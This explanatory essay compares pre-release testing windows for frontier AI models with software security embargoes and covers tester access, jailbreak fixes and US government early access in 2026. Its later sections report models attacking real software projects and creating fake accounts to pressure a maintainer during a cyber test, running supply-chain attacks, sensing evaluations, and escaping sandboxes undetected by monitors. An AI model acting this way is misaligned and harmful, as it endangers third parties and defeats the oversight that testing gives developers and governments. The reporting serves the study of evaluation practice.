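# Pre-deployment testing windows for AI models when several developers share the frontier

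## What is a pre-deployment testing window, and why compare it with a security embargo?

A pre-deployment testing window is the period before an AI model's general release when people outside the company that built it can test it. The testers may work for a government body, such as the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for a nonprofit, or for a private security firm. Some developers combine the window with staged access, which means releasing the model to successive groups, such as governments, then selected partners, then the public. Some outside reviewers get more than 20 working days with a model, while others get no access before the public release.

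Software security has an older arrangement that looks similar, called an embargo. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, the few people who know about it often agree to keep it secret until a set date, by which time a fix should be ready. An embargo is usually part of coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it later by agreement. Testing windows and embargoes both give a small group early access to something dangerous, in the hope that the group will use the time well. The main reason to compare them is that security people have worked this way since the 1980s and have a long record of what goes wrong.

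### One model, from training to release

A developer's own staff are the first people to use a new model. OpenAI delayed even their access to GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, because it had concluded that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. One way to meet that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no person guiding the work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and restricted its deployment for a time before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. An automatic monitor watched the model's work and paged humans who could stop it.

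Outside testers saw different versions of Astra, depending on what they were testing for. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, had a pre-release checkpoint, a "helpful-only" checkpoint without the biological safeguards, and two configurations with safeguards on. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. SecureBio could use the helpful-only version to estimate what the model could do for someone who got past all of them, and the safeguarded versions to see what an ordinary user could get out of it. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI systems, had a near-final version for three days and could read its chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, for two of them. Irregular, a security lab, set Astra hacking challenges in sandboxes with no public internet. UK AISI ran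 it through simulated security exercises in which other models generated every tool's responses, so that Astra could not reach a real system.

Four private red-teaming firms, which attack systems to find their weak points, tested Astra's safeguards. They used a special testing interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so they had much more information than an ordinary customer gets.

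Developers fix problems while testing is still under way. OpenAI's own red-teamers, who could read the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that drew out help with writing exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and went on testing those. The four outside firms found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity, but outside testing of Astra's successor did lead to a fix. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when OpenAI had switched its separate filters off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The model had refused throughout with the production safeguards on, so the fix did not close a gap that users could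 have exploited, but it repaired a second layer of protection that is useful if the filters fail.

Astra's release did not follow the simple order of governments, then partners, then the public. Two days before launch, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that access for advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a small group of testers and later to defenders through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for vetted security users. Everyone else got a more restricted Astra. It refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that an attacker could abuse a flaw), as The Next Web (2026) reported, and business customers cannot use it until an administrator switches it on. In OpenAI's tests of proof-of-concept writing, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The defenders' advantage was therefore mostly in what they were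 permitted to do with Astra, since the public also had the model but could not use it for the riskiest work.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had earlier given partners a head start. In April 2026 it shared its Mythos model with selected companies, including Apple and NVIDIA, under a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could harden their software against AI attacks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Ordinary subscribers got many of the same capabilities in June, in a model named Fable. Partners can also keep separate access after a public release. When Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale in September, it reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

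The US government has adopted a similar sequence as policy. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, concerns "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The government invites developers to give it access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners", the organisations chosen for early access. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reproduces the wording of this provision. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary.

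### What a window is for

All this activity serves three purposes, and it pays to keep them apart.

Measurement means learning what the model can do. Irregular, for instance, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. Such a result can change whether and how the developer releases the model, but it doesn't protect anyone until someone acts on it. It also becomes outdated. UK AISI lists reasons to test again after release: the developer may connect the model to new tools, or outsiders may publish a new agent framework (software that lets a model carry out long tasks) that makes the model more capable than before.

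Repair means fixing the safeguards. For example, *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank CEPA, reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 related to biological weapons, and that all of them had fixes before release.

The head start is the time defenders get to prepare. Unlike the other two, it helps people who may never use the model. For example, a browser maker that uses an early model to look for security flaws in its own browser protects that browser's users.

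The three purposes have different requirements. Measurement requires deep access to a version close to the one the developer will ship. For repair, engineers need the findings early enough to act on them. A head start is of little use unless the partners maintain important software and have time to write patches and get them installed. A window of a few days might produce some useful measurements without helping defenders at all.

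### One software flaw, from report to patch

Suppose a researcher finds a memory error in a library that reads image files, and nearly every Linux system includes that library. An attacker who knew about the error could take over a computer by sending it a picture.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the handling of such flaws since 1988. Its manual is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* by Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017), which CERT/CC now maintains online as the *CVD Guide*. The online edition defines the process as gathering information from finders, coordinating how the people concerned share it, and disclosing the flaw and its remedies, eventually to the public. CERT/CC's *Why This Guide* summarizes the process as a loop in which whoever knows about the flaw keeps asking what to do with the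 knowledge and whom else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to inform.

The first people to tell about the flaw in the image library are its maintainers. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to prepare by setting up a channel for reports, a private place to develop patches, and an embargo list of people to warn before public disclosure. The maintainers write the fix in private because a public fix would show attackers where the flaw was.

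The next people to tell are those who package the library for users. Many of them read linux-distros, a private mailing list for security contacts at Linux distributions, whose rules appear in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Its members include Debian, Arch Linux, Chrome OS, Amazon's Linux and a Microsoft team. A companion list adds non-Linux systems such as FreeBSD and Oracle Solaris. Anyone who posts there accepts certain duties, and Openwall asks reporters to consider telling the software's own developers first, so that a fix is ready when the distributions hear of the problem.

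The embargo starts with the first post to the list, whether or not a fix exists. The reporter may propose an end date, but the embargo usually lasts no more than seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The Linux kernel's security team instead starts counting when a fix exists, which makes coordination between the two awkward. During the embargo, each distribution builds and tests its own patched package. On the agreed day, the distributions ship their packages, and the reporter must immediately publish the flaw on a public list, oss-security.

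Users are still at risk when a vulnerability is published, because they still have to install the patch and attackers can now read about the flaw. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* separates disclosure, which ends with publication, from vulnerability management, which covers what computer owners do next.

### How far the comparison holds

Side by side, the two periods look like this.

| | Embargo on a software flaw | Testing window for a model |
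|---|---|---|
| What is secret | How the flaw works, and usually that it exists | The model itself, weak points in its safeguards, some test results |
| Who must keep the secret | The finder, the maintainers and everyone on the private list | The developer, its testers and any early partners |
| What ends the period | The date the parties agreed, or a leak | The developer's decision to release |
| What is safer afterwards | Every system whose owner installs the patch | The tested model, if testing led to repairs, and any software that partners fixed in time |

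The first row omits a difference in what can leak. A flaw can be described in an email, and anyone who reads the description knows the flaw. A model like Astra stays on the developer's servers, so a tester who reaches it through an interface can leak results or a jailbreak but not the model itself. For the same reason, the developer can be fairly open about what is coming. OpenAI publicly described what Astra could do to a browser before anyone could buy access to it. By contrast, a researcher who announced that a particular image library had a critical hole would already have told attackers where to look.

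The third row differs too. The linux-distros list's rules limit how long a flaw can be kept secret, so nobody on the list can withhold one for a year. A testing window has no such external limit. OpenAI chose to delay Astra for several weeks and released it when its leadership, advised by an internal safety group, decided the safeguards were sufficient.

Testing windows and coordinated disclosure overlapped in one case. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers during the testing window, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure.

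The comparison is weaker when it comes to fixing the problem. A programmer could permanently remove the defect in the image library. Astra's skill at finding software flaws is part of what customers pay for, and it also helps defenders, so the developer can only try to control who uses it and for what. OpenAI concedes that any model of this type is likely to have some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. A testing window therefore ends with a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas an embargo normally ends with a patch.

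Other developers are a larger problem. Debian and Amazon ship the same faulty library, so one patch works for both. Parallel discovery is when two parties independently find the same flaw or reach the same capability. It is common enough in security that CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists it among the standard problems. If a second researcher finds the flaw during the embargo, the secret may get out, but the patch will still fix the flaw, whoever found it. Parallel discovery has a worse consequence with AI models, because a rival's model is a separate product with its own weights and safeguards. Nothing OpenAI does to Astra's refusals changes the rival's model, so an attacker whom Astra refuses can ask that one instead.

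The work of defenders does carry over. If a browser maker uses early access to find and patch a hole, that hole is closed to every attacker, whichever model they use. This only helps if the defender finds the same hole the attacker would have found. So the head start resembles an embargo fairly closely, but repair resembles it much less.

### Rivals, lag and open weights

How much a rival matters depends on how good its model is and when that model comes out. Two developers' models are at parity when they are roughly equal on a stated capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The capability has to be stated because a model can match the leader at writing code but trail it at breaking into networks. For example, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, and UK AISI reports that it trails the leading US models on cyber tasks.

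Capability lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival's model that performs about as well. A leading developer that holds its model back for testing therefore shortens the lag, even if the rival works no faster.

Suppose a developer gives partners a model on 1 March and plans to release it to everyone on 1 May. The partners expect a two-month head start over attackers. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards on 1 April, they get only one month. The head start ends when attackers can first use the capability from any source, and the developer controls only its own release date.

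The hardest case is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Filters, monitoring and account bans depend on the model running on the developer's servers, so they no longer work once someone has downloaded the weights. Further training can also remove the model's refusals. The developer cannot recall the model, and a weakness that a tester reports a week after publication stays in every copy already made. The developer therefore has to finish any testing and repair meant to protect those copies before release.

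What does early access still achieve when rival developers, some of whom publish their weights, reach the same capability on their own schedules? The answer may differ for measurement, repair and the head start.

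## How long do outside testers get, and what have they found?

In published cases, outside testers usually get between three days and three weeks with a new model before its release. Some of these periods appear in developers' system cards (the technical reports that accompany a release), and others only in the testers' own write-ups. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects published figures up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the entries deserve some caution, although nearly all come with a quotation from the original document. The list leaves out every model whose developer gave no duration, so it can't show what is typical.

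The table follows miclchen's list through GPT-5.5. The later rows come from developers, press reports and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. An API lets a tester's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model and release | Tester | From first access to launch | Length of access or work | Version and kind of access |
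|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (history) | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | – | Snapshots from several stages of training and safeguards |
| o1-preview, September 2024 (history) | METR | 9 days | 6 days | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | – | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days, or "three weeks" | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | Pre-release checkpoint |
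| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Under a week | Early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Shorter, but undisclosed | Two checkpoints |
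| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days | Two checkpoints |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | – | 10 business days | API, reasoning visible |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | – | 3 days | Near-final version, reasoning visible for 2 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | – | 10 business days | API |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | At least 47 days | – | Early snapshot, API |
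| Claude Mythos 5.2 | UK AISI | – | – | Pre-release version, safeguards off |

Testers had less working time than the calendar dates suggest. METR finished with o1-preview three days before launch. UK AISI received its snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts the time that UK AISI and Apollo had for their evaluations at less than a week. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR wrote of three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted working days. The GPT-4o figure is the least certain, because miclchen inferred it from the start of red-teaming in early March and the launch on 13 May, and individual red-teamers may have had the model for less time.

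In July 2026 some testers complained to Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The table only partly supports this. METR's time rose from six days on o1-preview to three weeks on GPT-5. It later had ten business days for Mythos 5.1, whose reasoning it could read (METR, 2026), and ten for Opus 5.5, on which it ran five tasks (METR, 2026). UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models shrank from eight days on Opus 4.5 to three working days on Opus 4.6. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (ITPro, 2026) reports that UK AISI then got no early access to Mythos 5.1, the first time Anthropic had left it out. Almost no testers in the table got the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

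Which version testers get matters as much as how long they have it. METR (2026) dates its observations of an early Mythos 5.2 snapshot to 23 September. Anthropic released the model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR judged the snapshot a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a tester can verify, and that judgement probably holds for the released model too. A finding about refusals would be less likely to hold, because a developer can retrain refusal behaviour quickly, as OpenAI did when SecureBio complained about GPT-6.2 Astra.

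Published accounts give the least detail on whether testers had the safeguards on or off. A tester who has only the filtered version can easily mistake a blocked answer for a lack of ability. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded one developer whose testers could use the model both with its normal filters and without them. The longest continuous access that developer gave outside testers lasted between two and three weeks.

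### What a tester cannot do in a week

Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports, standards and research, and consulted experts. They conclude that testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. A team can run public benchmarks, try familiar prompting tricks and attack the model with tools it already has. It usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model, build the software that lets the model work through the test as an agent, or repeat a run that broke. The likely result is a false negative, where the tests miss a dangerous capability that the model has.

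This conclusion is a reasoned judgement. Nobody has tested it by giving two equally good teams the same model, one for a week and one for five, and comparing what they found. Charnock and colleagues also see a drawback to longer windows. Over 20 business days, the developer may keep changing the model until the version under test no longer resembles the one it ships. Still, the testers' own accounts fit the paper's conclusion well.

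Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February without a formal assessment from Apollo. A model can behave well in tests for deception and sabotage because it recognises the test, a worry Apollo had already raised about the low deception rates of Sonnet 4.5. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed for Opus 4.6 would take "a significant amount of time", and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

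I think Apollo was right to decline, because readers of a system card tend to take "the testers found nothing serious" as a clearance, even when the testers had barely started.

METR ran into a similar limit with Mythos 5 in June 2026. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had evaluated had solved, so the tests set no upper bound. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations and information.

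METR had too few hard tasks, so more time alone would not have been enough. It measures a model's ability as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for the tasks the model can complete. The Decoder reports that METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours and that Mythos Preview was the first model to score in that range. Testers have to build harder tasks before a window opens, and some are expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

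Testers also need deeper access to models than a chat window gives them. Most have black-box access, so they send requests and read the replies, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access exposes all the model's internal workings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research showing that tests of outputs alone miss risks. Developers worry that deeper access could leak their designs or even the weights, though Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces and on-site work can contain most of that risk.

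Testers can get more out of a short window by asking the developer for information. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and supplemented these with its own tests. This lets testers assess more in ten days, but it makes the result depend on the company under review. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text.

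METR later got much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore limits what the public learns from measurement even when the testers see a great deal.

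### What outside testing has changed

Outside testing has its best record in finding flaws that developers then fix. In September 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, announced that CAISI and UK AISI had found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, which the companies then fixed. CAISI combined two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of that computer and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. The two institutes also attacked Anthropic's filters for weapons-related content and found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

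CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version, so a testing window is not strictly necessary for fixing safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix them whenever someone reports a weakness. Early testing lets the developer do this before the public is exposed, as OpenAI did with the weaknesses UK AISI found in GPT-5's biological safeguards.

The record from 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before release. In June, however, Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos for all users after the US government claimed that a jailbreak put the models at risk, and then tightened their safeguards, ITPro reported. Anthropic called the problem potentially narrow, but testing before release had not resolved it.

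In nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI cyber test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then standard in the institute's cyber tests, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

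UK AISI identified the incident in July, after METR had published its pre-deployment summary of the model. UK AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default and strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. UK AISI also looked for such behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, a model from one of Anthropic's rivals, this time in simulation. The model carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

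These incidents support an older objection to testing windows. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests just before release suit products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. An AI model can do damage while it is still inside the company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a smart misaligned model would cause harm during training or internal tests. On this view, outside testers should start during training, because a longer window just before release would come too late.

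### Testing a model that suspects a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December 2026, presents results from the institute's pre-release testing. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

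The 96% measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it believed this or behaved differently because of it. For a narrower measure, Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and they count a transcript only if awareness of the test appears to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The 96% and 43% come from different scenarios and use different definitions, so the gap between them means little. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

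That is hard to estimate when the rate is so high. The obvious method is to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. At 96%, only four of every hundred runs fall in the second group. The model may have suspected a test in some of those four as well, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words.

Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, but bad behaviour still counts. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the July incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment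 even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Capability tests are less affected when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests related to the incident, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The answer matters a lot for anyone deciding whether to release a model, and a few more days of the same tests would not provide it.

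Access to a model's reasoning may not settle it either. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. UK AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) notes that the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

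### Which results depended on being ahead

Most of these results would have been useful even if the developer had not been ahead of its rivals. A vulnerability in ChatGPT Agent was worth fixing regardless of what Anthropic had released that month, and UK AISI would have wanted to know that Mythos 5 attacks third parties' software even if other companies sold better models.

Some measurements lose part of their value once a rival catches up. *How good is Mythos?* describes "The Last Ones", a UK AISI exercise that simulates a 32-step network attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step in at least one of ten attempts. Such a result gives governments early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do, but only while no comparable model is on general sale. The same is true of METR's finding that Mythos 5 solved tasks beyond any public model METR had evaluated.

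Partners' head start depends most directly on the developer having a lead, and the evidence on how much of a head start Mythos Preview gave them is disputed. In partner reports collected by Epoch AI, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noted that the model could chain several minor bugs into a serious exploit, and Amazon's cloud division found further ways to strengthen some of its best-tested code. Epoch AI cautions that earlier models might have found the same flaws with as much spending, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If so, part of the partners' gain came from the funding and didn't require early access.

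## What early access have governments gained in 2026?

At the start of 2026 the US government had agreements with two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to test their new models. By May it had agreements with five. For about four weeks in June and July it also had a say in who could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. Testing does not give the government that power. Government testers find out what a model can do and tell the developer, who still decides when to release it and to whom. Officials who control access to a model don't need to have tested it.

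### Mythos Preview and the testing agreements

The sequence began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, among them Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic restricted access because Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it.

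Anthropic described its dealings with the government at this stage only as ongoing discussions about the model's cyber abilities. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sacks thought the warning had frightened people, but acknowledged some truth in it.

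On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

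The agreements let CAISI evaluate models both before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified environments. The testing is mainly for measurement, though NIST also hopes the results will lead developers to make voluntary improvements to their products. NIST's announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing period or a power to stop a release.

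### Executive Order 14409

Meanwhile, the White House was working on an executive order. Trump planned to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours before the signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry in what was otherwise "practically the same document".

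The number of days matters a lot when rivals are close. On 26 June OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 80 days earlier. If the government had taken 90 days with Mythos Preview from that announcement, Anthropic's partners would still have been waiting for it when OpenAI announced a model about as good on this test.

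Section 3 of the order sets out the procedure. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), consulting other officials, develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. They also work out the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
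2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to this access.
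4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The director's "determination" in the second step could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model crosses it, or both. BGR interprets it as giving the director the final say on which models are covered.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before the partners get the model, although AsiaOne, for example, described them as a period before public release. Under the order, a developer that plans to give its partners access on 1 May could give the government the model on 1 April or on 28 April. The partners might then have the model for a week or for three months before the public does, because the order sets no length for their stage. The order therefore doesn't guarantee the government a minimum time for measurement or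 defenders a head start. Still, a full 30 days, or about 21 working days, would be more than outside testers usually get.

The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so section 3 would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

Finally, the order bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This protection is limited to section 3, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Those powers include export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

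### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. During a testing window in the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

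At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from accessing either model. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and Fortune (2026) confirmed that it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

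The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique gave an attacker nothing new, because every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

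Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw "any factual basis for this action".

Still, the government had some reason for caution. Officials had learned of a flaw in the safeguards of a model, and Anthropic itself considered a less restricted version of that model too dangerous for the public. Officials may not have known how much further the technique for exploiting the flaw could go. A short pause to find out would have been defensible.

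The directive was poorly suited to that worry, though. It restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. It also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners. As worded, it also barred the British government's testers, who had helped check the safeguards a few weeks earlier. A foreign government's access to an American model evidently depends on the US government as well as the developer.

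On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return for a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 returned first, despite being the more dangerous model, because officials could approve its users in advance. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the intervening work with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

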